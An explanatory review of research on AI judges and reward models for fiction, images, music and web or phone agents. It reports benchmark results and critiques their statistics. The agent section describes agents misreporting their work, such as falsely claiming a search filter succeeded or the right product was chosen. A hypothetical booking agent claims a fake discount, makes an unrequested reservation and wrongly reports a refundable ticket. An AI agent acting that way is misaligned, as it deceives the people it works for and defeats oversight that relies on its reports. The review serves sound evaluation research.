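A judge can do well on a collection of stories by rejecting those with bad grammar or factual errors, without recognising good fiction. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench in *Beyond Correctness* to prevent this. They had 20 models respond to requests in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews, and discarded responses with serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one and the scores differed by at least one point, and rejected pairs with large differences in length. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

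On these pairs, where guessing scores 50%, 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9% and seven reward models averaged 58.2%. The best result, 81.8% in English, came from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Judge | Fiction | Poetry | Scripts | All English | All Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6% | 92.0% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 73.3% |
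| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 71.0% | 68.0% | 56.5% | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 80.0% | 34.8% | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60.1% | 64.0% | 43.5% | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 46.7% | 72.0% | 21.7% | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The genre columns are for English, and some of the large differences between them rest on very few pairs. Nearly all the scores for scripts are multiples of 1/23, and those for poems are multiples of 1/25, so there were apparently only 23 pairs of scripts and 25 of poems. A score of 35% on 23 pairs is compatible with a true rate above 50%. Still, 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50% on the same scripts, which suggests that they shared a preference the annotators did not. The annotators' guidelines for scripts covered stage directions, sets and sound effects. The LLM judges had only a general instruction about creativity, style and emotional effect, so they may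 have judged the scripts by different criteria.

The 53.9% average also covers large differences between judges. On 1,200 pairs, guessing would rarely score more than three points away from 50%, so Doubao and Gemini were clearly responding to something the annotators valued. OpenAI o3 scored 42% in Chinese, clearly worse than chance. It tended to prefer the texts the annotators liked less, so it was applying a different standard.

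The pessimistic reading of these results is that models can detect errors but can't judge creative quality. One small model matched 81.8% of the labels, which counts against the version of this reading in which readers' preferences are too random for any model to predict. Random disagreement among the annotators therefore can't explain why most of the other models are near 50%.

One score of 81.8% doesn't show that the problem is solved, or that reasoning solved it. Two related reward models that also reason before judging scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and LLM judges with extended reasoning did no better than those without it. The model may also have benefited from a difference in length. The researchers intended to match the lengths, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792, so some very long texts account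 for much of the gap. Testing a rule that always picks the longer text would show how much of the 81.8% could come from length alone.

### Do judges learn to prefer predictable stories?

LLM judges may favour stories written by models, as they did sections of research papers written by models. Tutone and colleagues asked people and an LLM judge to rate 100 human and 100 AI stories on 11 qualities, without saying who wrote them. People rated the two groups similarly on nine qualities, including creativity, and preferred the AI stories on the other two. The LLM judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 and gave every one of them full marks for creativity. On the human stories, its ratings of surprise were almost uncorrelated with people's (0.01).

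One possible explanation is that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant affects its writing and its taste in the same way. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They measured how predictable a story was by feeding it to another model and recording the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

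surprise = average of −ln(p) over the story's tokens

Stories by the original, untrained version of Zephyr averaged 2.105, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% for each token. After the first stage of training, the average fell to 1.581, or about 21%, so the writing was 25% less surprising by this measure. OLMo-2's stories became 7% to 9% less surprising.

The models' preferences as judges barely changed. Each version compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family, seeing each pair in both orders. When the researchers asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one rose by even one percentage point. The test used only ten writing prompts, so a shift of about five points is still possible on the pairs that differed most.

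Training did make the models fail a basic check on one question. The researchers paired stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which was "better", every version chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was "more creative", the untrained models still passed, but every trained one failed. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". Larger models may well pass this check, but it takes little effort to run before relying on a judge's ratings of creativity.

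These results don't contradict those of Tutone and colleagues, because a judge could prefer AI stories for some reason other than their predictability. In their study, the LLM judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to its elaboration ratings. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training made judges more likely to call the longer story more creative. These findings suggest that judges reward detail and length.

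It's also hard to test whether a judge prefers predictable stories regardless of their quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in how predictable they were. When they made Zephyr choose its words more randomly, some stories stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. A judge might reject that story only because of the contradiction, not because it is less predictable.

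### Damaging good prose on purpose

Scrambling a story gives researchers a reference label that doesn't depend on taste, since almost any reader would prefer the original. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) used subtler damage to find out what a judge responds to. Moëll took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and wrote six weaker versions of each. The model DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10 in five runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored them once. The table shows how many points the passages lost on average.

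| Change to the passage | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler words | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Imagery removed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rhythm made uniform | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Author's voice made generic | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| All of these together | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The effects varied widely between authors. With DeepSeek as the judge, removing the author's voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4. A rubric that gave voice the same weight for every writer would not reflect that difference.

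DeepSeek's written reasoning often praised precise vocabulary, yet replacing "spiteful" with "mean" and similar changes hardly lowered the scores. This suggests that its explanations are a poor guide to what affects its verdicts. But the size of each drop also depends on how much of the passage Moëll changed, and breaking up the sentences alters nearly every line, while replacing a few words leaves most of the passage intact. No people scored the versions, so human readers might barely mind the simpler words.

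The passages were also famous. In a related test, the author's name or the book's title appeared in DeepSeek's reasoning for four of five literary passages. When Moëll wrote imitations of the five authors on new subjects, the imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3. Recognition may explain part of the gap, but the imitations were probably also worse. A test using excellent passages by little-known writers would better separate the effect of recognition from that of quality.

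Damaged versions of a story can show that a judge detects a loss of quality, but not how it should choose between two good stories with different strengths. A developer has to decide whose taste the judge should follow in that choice.

### Judges fitted to one reader

The simplest way to make a judge follow one reader's taste is to describe that taste in the prompt. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) includes a prompt that casts the judge as the fiction editor of a literary magazine who values restraint and precise images and dislikes melodrama. In that role, the judge picks which of two stories it would rather publish or read. This method requires readers to describe their own taste accurately, which many can't do.

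Another way is to learn the reader's priorities from their choices. Cao and colleagues keep a judge's verdicts on single qualities and fit a weight w to each one:

P(A beats B) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Here d is positive if A has more of a quality and negative if B has more, and b is a constant. For the two train stories, let d be +1 for pace, since A is faster, and −1 for restraint, since B is quieter, and let b be zero. If Ana's weights are 2 for pace and 1 for restraint, the sum is 1 and the model predicts that she will choose A with probability 0.73. If Chloe's weights are the other way round, the sum is −1 and the probability is 0.27. The judge describes the stories the same way for both readers but recommends A to Ana and B to Chloe.

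Cao and colleagues fitted such weights to collections of labels, not to individuals. Across 21 judges and 17 collections, this raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three collections where they varied the number of labels, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labels. A publisher might reasonably be asked to make that many choices, but it would be a lot to ask of a parent.

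*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge built to predict individual experts' answers on the Torrance-based writing test. The judge uses a "curiosity score", which measures how much an expert's written explanation changes the model's expected verdict. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 with the experts, compared with 0.17 for ordinary training on the same verdicts and explanations.

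There are two reasons to doubt that this judge learned each expert's taste. By definition, calculating the curiosity score requires the expert's explanation, which usually reveals the verdict. If the researchers used explanations for the test stories too, the judge was nearly given the answer. The judge also distinguished only three expert identities, although ten experts had marked the stories, so each identity probably covered several people.

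Even a judge that predicted one reader's preferences perfectly could be criticized for measuring what that reader likes rather than how good the story is. Chloe can think the runaway engine is the better story and still prefer the old one. Asking which story the judge would rather "publish or read" mixes the two, since an editor may publish a story they wouldn't read for pleasure. A judge fitted to one reader also copies that reader's blind spots, such as impatience with long sentences.

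How much this matters depends on the purpose. A parent choosing a bedtime story wants one the child will like, but a prize jury wants more than that, and a judge fitted to one juror would give that juror a second vote. The same objection applies to majority labels, because they measure what most readers like.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* describes Zou and Xu's argument that a rubric states in advance what counts as good, while a creative work can succeed in a way that nobody anticipated. This limit also applies to rubrics that developers learn from admired human writing, as in RL-XAR.

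Researchers could test whether liking and merit differ by asking each reader which of two stories they enjoyed more and which is better written. If readers agreed with each other much more often about which is better written, a judge could learn a shared standard from those answers and individual tastes from the answers about enjoyment. If they disagreed equally on both questions, a judge fitted to one reader might be as good as any other.

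## Visual art and music

Visual art may be harsh, plain or strange on purpose, so the most attractive picture isn't always the best one. Suppose a parent making a poster for a ghost train at the school fair asks for a dim, grainy picture of an engine half lost in fog. A reward model that has learned what people usually find attractive may give a higher score to a bright, sharp picture of a smiling engine, which would be useless for a ghost train.

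### Asking for an unattractive picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training image generators towards one universal taste narrows artistic expression. To test reward models, they took 300 ordinary photograph captions and a set of image-rating guidelines that describe good and bad results for qualities such as lighting, colour and detail. For each caption, they picked two to four of these qualities at random, and a Qwen model rewrote the caption to ask for the bad results. An image generator then drew one picture from each version of the caption.

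The reward models scored both pictures against the rewritten caption. A model was correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that followed the caption better. A large Qwen model provided the reference labels, and its ratings agreed well with people's (weighted kappa of 0.80).

| Model | Trained on human preferences | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no | 96.5% |
| CLIP | no | 91.3% |
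| PickScore | yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | yes | 38.1% |

BLIP, like CLIP, only measures how well a picture matches a caption. Several of the reward models build on one of these, yet they did worse on this test. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models can understand the unusual requests and that preference training biases them against the resulting images.

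The high scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. The accuracy and F1 figures imply that the picture from the rewritten caption was the right answer in at least 90% of pairs, so a model that always chose the odd picture would also have scored at least 90%. HPSv3 still did poorly, since it must have chosen the conventional picture most of the time.

In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated pictures that expressed happiness, then edited them to express anger, fear or sadness while trying to keep everything else the same. When the request described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

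HPSv3 also gave low scores to real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or odd lighting. Language models selected 2,928 of these from a collection of professional work and described each one twice, with and without its style. An image generator made a clean picture from the description without the style. HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean picture against the full description, and gave the clean picture 5.9 points more on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Part of this gap may come from HPSv3 favoring the polish of generated images, since only the clean picture in each pair was generated. Comparing a grainy photograph with a clean photograph of the same subject would remove that difference.

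About 10,000 historic paintings also scored poorly, averaging 5.86, which would have placed them tenth out of twelve in HPSv3's August 2025 ranking of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. Guo and colleagues point out that BLIP matched the paintings to their descriptions almost perfectly, and infer that reward models understood the paintings but penalised them. This evidence is only suggestive for HPSv3, because it shows what BLIP can recognise rather than what HPSv3 can.

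### In defence of an average taste

One reply is that these models are only meant to predict what people like on average. Guo and colleagues accept that the models do what their developers intended, and that an average preference exists statistically. Most people who ask for a picture of a dog want an attractive one, so average taste is a sensible default. On this view, the low score for *The Scream* is a prediction that most people would prefer other images, which may well be true.

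This reply works for the paintings but not for the rewritten captions. The reward models receive the request along with the picture, and developers use their scores to measure how well the picture follows the request as well as how appealing it is. If average raters saw the parent's request for a foggy engine, they would probably choose the foggy engine. A model that still scores the smiling one higher is predicting something other than what raters would choose for that request.

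The average also comes from a selected group. According to Guo and colleagues, 89% of the people who labelled images for HPSv3 were between 18 and 40. They had to agree with professional artists on 80% of a test, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. Dropping disputed pairs makes the labels cleaner but also removes many cases where an unusual picture divided opinion.

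Even when average ratings are measured perfectly, the poster with the highest average can be nobody's first choice. Suppose half the parents rate a gloomy poster 9 out of 10 and a cheerful one 2, while the other half do the reverse. Both posters average 5.5, so a bland poster that everyone rates 6 has the highest average.

An image generator can make attractive pictures and still follow its prompts faithfully. Google's Nano Banana did well both on ordinary requests and on requests for deliberately unattractive images. But DanceFlux, which was trained partly on HPSv2.1's scores, usually matched the rewritten caption no better when given that caption than when given only the original.

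### Judges that learn one person's taste

One way to avoid averaging is to give the judge examples of what a particular person likes. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) does this with a judge called PIGReward. One model looks at pairs of pictures the person has already chosen between and writes an explanation for each choice. A second model uses these explanations to pick criteria that suit the person and a new pair of pictures, then scores both pictures on each criterion and adds up the scores. PIGReward needs no further training for a new user.

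To test it, Lee and colleagues asked individual people to rank pictures by personal preference. Each person ranked between 5 and 15 sets of four pictures, with every set based on one simple prompt. This produced 75 records.

PIGReward predicted 85% of the choices in this test. GPT-4o, which was given the same past choices, predicted 64%, and the best general reward model, which was given none, predicted 68%. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/106, so the test apparently had only 106 comparisons, but a gap of 17 points or more is still too large to explain by chance.

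The test favours personal judges because Lee and colleagues removed sets of pictures that were unlikely to divide opinion. On Pick-a-Pic, an older collection of ordinary preferences, PIGReward scored 64%, compared with 62% for the untrained model it builds on. Learning someone's taste therefore seems to help most when tastes clearly differ.

Personalisation may not help with the ghost train. If the parent has always chosen bright, cheerful pictures, a personalised judge could reject the foggy engine even though the parent has just asked for it. A judge needs to give an explicit request priority over both the person's history and the average.

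### How the label "made by AI" changes ratings

People's ratings of a picture also depend on who or what they believe made it. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* describes an experiment in which 119 people rated 28 images for qualities such as skill, emotion and likability. For each person, the researchers randomly labeled 14 images "AI-made" and 14 "human-made", so the same images appeared under both labels.

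Ratings averaged 0.18 points lower under the AI label. The largest drops were in how expensive (0.45 points) and how skilful (0.30) the images seemed. The overall effect size was 0.51, meaning the average drop was about half as large as the typical variation in the drop between participants. If the drops followed a bell curve, about 70% of participants rated the AI-labelled images lower.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites similar effects for music and for paintings at an art fair. In one study, an AI label lowered ratings even though participants said they couldn't tell the works apart. In another, people lowered their ratings of an image after learning that AI had made it. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to a human maker.

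*Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that people preferred AI-generated pictures to human paintings in similar styles when they saw no labels. People's apparent preference for human or AI art may therefore depend on whether researchers tell them which is which.

This makes the reference label unstable. A judge that sees only the picture gives it the same score whatever the caption, so it can't match both the blind ratings and the informed ones. The informed ratings can be reasonable, because someone who admires a painting partly for the painter's skill has a good reason to think less of it on learning that there was no painter. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review, also notes that learning about an artist's history, message or skill tends to increase non-experts' interest and understanding more than their pleasure.

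The problem is smaller when a developer compares two image generators, because both pictures are AI-generated. It is much larger when researchers compare generated pictures with human art, or use human art to train a judge. In those cases, they need to decide what raters should know about the pictures' origin and record that with the ratings.

### Scoring a collection and scoring a song

A song unfolds over time, so a judge can't take it in all at once. If the parent asks a model for a train song for the birthday party, the first verse may be charming and the last chorus may be incoherent. The judge also has to assess the lyrics, the voice and the accompaniment, and whether they suit one another. It has few facts to check. It can confirm that the song includes the requested banjo, but it can't prove a melody wrong as it could a date on an invitation.

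The Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), an established measure, applies the FID formula to sound, comparing the average and spread of generated recordings with those of a reference collection. Like FID, it works only on whole sets, so as Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *CMI-RewardBench*, it cannot help choose between individual tracks.

Applying FAD to one song would be misleading because the song closest to the reference average would always score best, however dull it was. Suppose a single number describes each song, and the reference collection has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A single song has no spread, so its score is (5 − x)² + 2², where x is the song's number. Lower scores are better, and a song at 5 scores 4 while a song at 7 scores 8.

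Newer models score each track separately. SongEval's reward model, for example, was trained on ratings of full-length songs for qualities such as coherence and memorability. CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, measures how well a recording matches a written description. Ma and colleagues wanted one judge for all the ways people now request music, which may combine a description, lyrics and a reference recording.

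### CMI-RewardBench

Ma and colleagues had 31 annotators compare 4,027 pairs of tracks from 23 music generators. For each pair, an annotator chose the track that followed the request better and, separately, the track that was more musical, meaning it sounded more like a finished, professional piece. The researchers set aside 500 pairs for testing.

They used the rest to train their own judge, CMI-RM, which adds a small network with about 30 million trainable parameters on top of an existing model of music and text that is kept fixed. They trained the network first on about 110,000 pairs labelled by the model Qwen3-Omni, then on the human labels together with expert ratings from another collection.

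The table shows how often each judge matched people's choices on musicality, where guessing scores 50%. The last column uses votes from Music Arena, a public site where users compare generated music and give one overall preference.

| Judge | All test pairs | Instrumental | With vocals | Music Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMI-RM | 78.2% | 75.6% | 80.6% | 73.4% |
| SongEval's reward model | 72.4% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 73.9% |
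| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 78.8% | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.8% | 73.2% | 58.4% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60.4% | 63.2% | 57.6% | 59.6% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are still weak judges of music, but their results suggest that the weakness is mainly in judging vocal music. On instrumental music, Gemini 3 Pro was only 2 points behind CMI-RM, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of it. On vocal music, both were about 20 points behind. Gemini 3 Pro also did worse with vocals on Music Arena, where it was right on 76% of instrumental pairs and 62% of vocal ones. These results don't show why the models do worse with vocals, and newer Gemini models may have less trouble with them.

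Checking the words isn't enough to judge a song, because a singer can pronounce every word correctly and still sound expressionless. Ma and colleagues transcribed the songs in the 250 test pairs that came with lyrics, and predicted that people would prefer the song whose words were closer to the lyrics in the request. Leaving out ties, this rule was right 60% of the time, while CMI-RM was right 76%.

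The request also affects judgments of musicality. When Ma and colleagues trained and tested a version of CMI-RM without the requests, accuracy on musicality fell from 75.6% to 70.2%. They suggest that annotators who read a request for a "lo-fi" track may hear poor sound quality as a musical choice. The same hiss would be a fault if the request were for a clean recording.

### Do judges need to hear the whole song?

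On Music Arena, CMI-RM was more accurate when it was given more of a track. For tracks between one and two minutes long, it was right 64% of the time with only the first ten seconds and 81% of the time with up to two minutes.

On the researchers' own test pairs, the extra time made little difference. Accuracy rose from 88% to 90% for tracks of the same length and fell from 76% to 74% for tracks over two minutes. This may be because the annotators listened to each track for a median of 13.5 seconds, although the average track lasted 69 seconds. If they often chose before the second verse, their labels mostly reflect how songs begin, and a judge trained on those labels would probably learn little about how songs should end.

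### The ceiling, and other listeners

To measure how consistent the human labels were, Ma and colleagues had three annotators label the test pairs again. The new musicality labels matched the original ones 75.2% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points. CMI-RM scored slightly higher, at 78.2%, but is still an imperfect judge.

The agreement ceiling formula implies that a perfect judge would match the original labels about 85% of the time if each new verdict came from one annotator. If each was the majority of three, the ceiling would be about 81%, because a majority is more reliable than one person, so more of the disagreement must come from mistakes in the original labels. CMI-RM is about 3 to 7 points below the ceiling, and Gemini 3 Pro is about 15 to 20 points below. If some pairs were much harder than others, the ceiling would be even lower, and CMI-RM could already have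 reached it.

The formula also assumes that a judge and the annotators make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for CMI-RM. The model was trained on thousands of labels from the same project as the test labels, so it could have learned habits that the annotators shared. Matching these habits raises its score but isn't evidence that it would agree with other listeners.

Music Arena offers a partial check, because its votes came from other people. CMI-RM's lead over Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 12 points to 5 there, and SongEval's reward model did as well as CMI-RM. CMI-RM's score of 73% is still far above chance, so some of what it learned clearly carries over. But people who visit a site to compare AI music are not typical listeners either.

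CMI-RM may also serve some listeners better than others. Ma and colleagues found that it tends to give higher musicality scores to classical, jazz and pop than to electronic or experimental music, although this had less effect when it chose between two tracks. It was also better at judging whether a track followed the request when the request was in English. Researchers could test for such gaps by recruiting fans of different genres and speakers of different languages, then checking whether the judge agrees with listeners in each group as often as they agree with each other. If it agreed much less often, it would be missing something that the group shares.

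### Could listening replace ratings?

Recruiting these listeners is expensive, and streaming services already record what millions of people play. A judge trained on plays would learn from ordinary listening instead of from paid annotators who hear 13 seconds of a song. But plays also depend on how people find a song. Ma and colleagues note that playlist data mostly reflects which styles people like, and doesn't show whether a generated song follows a request or is better than another version.

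Play counts can be a misleading measure of how listeners judge AI music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, but that low share doesn't establish that listeners have tried AI music and rejected it.

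However, many of the streams didn't come from listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically use automated accounts to play their own tracks and collect royalties. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 8% of streams across the whole catalogue were fraudulent. If 20 of every 1,000 streams are of AI tracks and 17 of those 20 are fraudulent, only 3 come from real listeners. The play count is then almost seven times the number of real streams, and a judge trained on it would learn to prefer whatever fraudsters upload.

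Other factors lower the count. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so few people come across them by chance. Deezer says this is why they get a small share of streams. New tracks also compete with decades of older music, so they can make up a large share of uploads but get few of the plays. Because Deezer labels AI tracks, some people may also avoid them for the same reason that participants gave AI-labelled pictures lower ratings.

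The label matters because few people can identify AI music by ear. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, participants heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% failed to tell them apart. If passing meant sorting all three correctly, at least one person in eight should have passed by guessing. Far fewer did, so many participants must have mistaken the AI songs for human ones. Deezer's detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks. It detects traces that music generators leave in the sound, usually inaudible to people, so it can identify a track's origin without measuring its quality.

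Saved tracks are also weak evidence of what people like. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music. But of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This could happen even if very few saved tracks were AI-generated. If the share were one in 1,000 and everyone had saved 850 tracks, about 57% of people would have at least one.

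A streaming service could get better evidence from an experiment. It could remove fraudulent accounts, randomly assign each listener one of two new songs without naming the maker, and record how many people finish the song and later return to it. Random assignment would remove the effects of recommendations and listeners' existing habits. The result would still measure how well a song holds attention, which is different from musical quality, since a good lullaby may put listeners to sleep before it ends.

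## Agents: judging what was done, how and with what side effects

An agent's output is whatever it has changed by the time it stops, such as a booking, an edited file or a sent message. A judge may see only some of these changes, whereas it can listen to a whole song.

Suppose the parent asks an agent to book a grandmother's flight to the train party. The ticket must be refundable and cost at most £200, and the flight must land before noon on Saturday. The agent compares airlines, fills in forms, pays with a saved card and reports that it has booked a refundable ticket. Researchers use the word "trajectory" for the full record of what an agent saw and did.

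### Four things to judge in one booking

The most obvious thing to check is the final state, which here is the booking. A program could look it up, but someone has to decide which bookings it should accept. If it accepts only the 9:15 flight on one airline, it will fail an agent that found a cheaper flight landing at 10:00. If it only checks that a ticket exists, it will pass an agent that bought a nonrefundable ticket.

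An agent can also get a good ticket by unacceptable means. It might have got the price under £200 by claiming a student discount for the grandmother, and the date, price and refund terms would all look fine. A bad step in written reasoning can spoil the answer, but a bad step by an agent can also spend money or deceive someone. Judging the steps can mislead too, because a clumsy search with several dead ends may have done no harm.

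Side effects are changes that the parent didn't ask for. While comparing fares, the agent might reserve a seat on a second airline, which will charge the card on Friday. Checking only the first airline's booking would not reveal the extra reservation, which is in a different account.

Finally, the agent may have misread the fare rules and said in its report that the ticket is refundable when it isn't. A judge that sees only the report, or trusts it over the screenshots, will repeat the mistake.

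### Fixed rules and the runs they reject

Benchmarks for agents often check the final state with fixed rules, much as coding benchmarks run tests. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared such rules and 12 LLM judges with human experts. It used 1,302 runs by four models on 351 web tasks, which included shopping, posting on a forum and updating records in office software. Six experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. When a second expert labelled some of the runs, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

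The rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. In one task, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only those three words.

The LLM judges erred the other way, by accepting failed runs. The most precise, based on GPT-4o, accepted 83.1% of the successful runs, but 30% of the runs it accepted had failed, compared with 16% of those the rules accepted. The table shows the success rates each method gave the four agents on WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks.

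| Agent | Experts | Fixed rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules rejected a much larger share of some agents' successes than of others', and wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. If they had rejected the same share of every agent's successes, the ranking would still have been correct. The GPT-4o judge made the same ranking error because it overrated Qwen.

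Fixed rules are not always this strict. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, checked the rules of AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, against human labels. The rules accepted 87.2% of the successful runs, and only 1.4% of the runs they accepted had failed. AndroidWorld's rules inspect the state of the phone, while some of the web rules compare text, which may explain part of the difference. Developers want LLM judges because fixed rules take separate work to write for every task.

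### Judges that believe the agent

Lù and colleagues also examined a GPT-4o judge's errors and found that it often accepted the agent's account. In one case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge, which had no screenshot, agreed. In another case, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

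Judges sometimes made mistakes even when the agent had made no false claims. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal and described it to the user but never bought it, yet the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

One defence is to withhold the agent's reasoning from the judge, which reduces accuracy only slightly if the judge has good screenshots. When Wang, Gu and colleagues gave judges three screenshots from each run, adding the agent's reasoning raised a GPT-5-mini judge's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% and did not change a Qwen judge's accuracy. With 48 screenshots and no reasoning, GPT-5-mini reached 90.8%. The agent's final message still matters when the task is to answer a question, but the judge should treat it as a claim to check.

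### Side effects are the least tested part

Lù and colleagues report side-effect results for only one judge model, GPT-4o mini. The experts found a side effect in about 7% of the runs it flagged. It caught between 32% and 76% of the runs with side effects, depending on whether it received screenshots, a text version of the page, both or neither.

Such a low figure can easily arise when side effects are rare. Suppose 2% of runs cause one, and a judge catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 18% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, it will flag 14 harmful ones and about 176 harmless ones, so only 7% of its warnings will be right. To make half of its warnings right, the judge would have to cut its false alarm rate from 18% to about 1.4%.

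GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and current models may do much better. But the three newer sets of labelled runs described below wouldn't show whether they do, because people labelled those runs for success or progress, not side effects.

A program can catch some side effects by comparing the whole system before and after the task. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) do this in *MM-ToolSandBox* with a simulated phone assistant that can use 511 tools. For each task, they list the changes that should occur and compare them with the changes that did. An LLM judge separately assesses the agent's conduct. Another checks the simulated user, also played by a language model, since an agent might fail because the user behaved incoherently.

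A full comparison could catch the reservation on the second airline, because it would appear as an unexpected change. Such a comparison is possible in a simulation, where one program can read everything, but no single snapshot covers the parent's real bank, inbox and airline accounts.

### Newer judges on phone tasks

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested six ways of judging on 931 phone runs by four agents across 59 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run as a success or a failure and settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often the judges matched these labels when using three of the five models the researchers tried.

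| What the judge works from | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 screenshots and the list of actions | 90.8% | 90.9% | 86.0% |
| All screenshots, with each tap marked | 90.6% | 89.8% | 84.7% |
| A text record of actions and screen contents | 88.2% | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Last screenshot and a summary of the steps | 82.8% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| A model-written list of subgoals, checked against screenshots | 78.1% | 83.7% | 81.3% |
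| Last screenshot and its screen contents | 76.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |

The method in the first row was the researchers' own simple baseline, and the others came from existing benchmarks. None of the more elaborate methods was significantly more accurate than the baseline with any model. With GPT-5-mini, the baseline also used about a sixth as many tokens as the method with marked taps.

The best accuracy, 90.9%, doesn't make the judge better than a person, even though it is higher than the 88.4% agreement between pairs of annotators. By the formula for the agreement ceiling, a perfect judge would match a single annotator about 94% of the time, and it should match labels settled by discussion more often.

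These judges also look much more precise than the web judges of 2025. Of the runs that at least three of the six methods approved using GPT-5-mini, only 10% had failed, compared with 30% of those GPT-4o approved on the web tasks. But about 53% of the phone runs were successful to begin with, compared with roughly 27% of the web runs in the three sets of tasks for which Lù and colleagues list success rates.

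Most of the apparent gain in precision could come from the different mix of runs. The published figures imply that the GPT-4o judge wrongly accepted about 13% of failed web runs. If it had accepted the same shares of successful and failed runs on the phone tasks, only about 13% of the runs it accepted would have been failures. The improvement in recognising success is clearer, since the vote accepted 93.3% of successful runs and GPT-4o accepted 83.1%.

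Two models can have similar accuracy as judges but make opposite mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and 30 were successes that the judges had rejected, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges had accepted. The judges had overlooked a condition, such as the "nearest" car park, or passed a task that was only partly finished.

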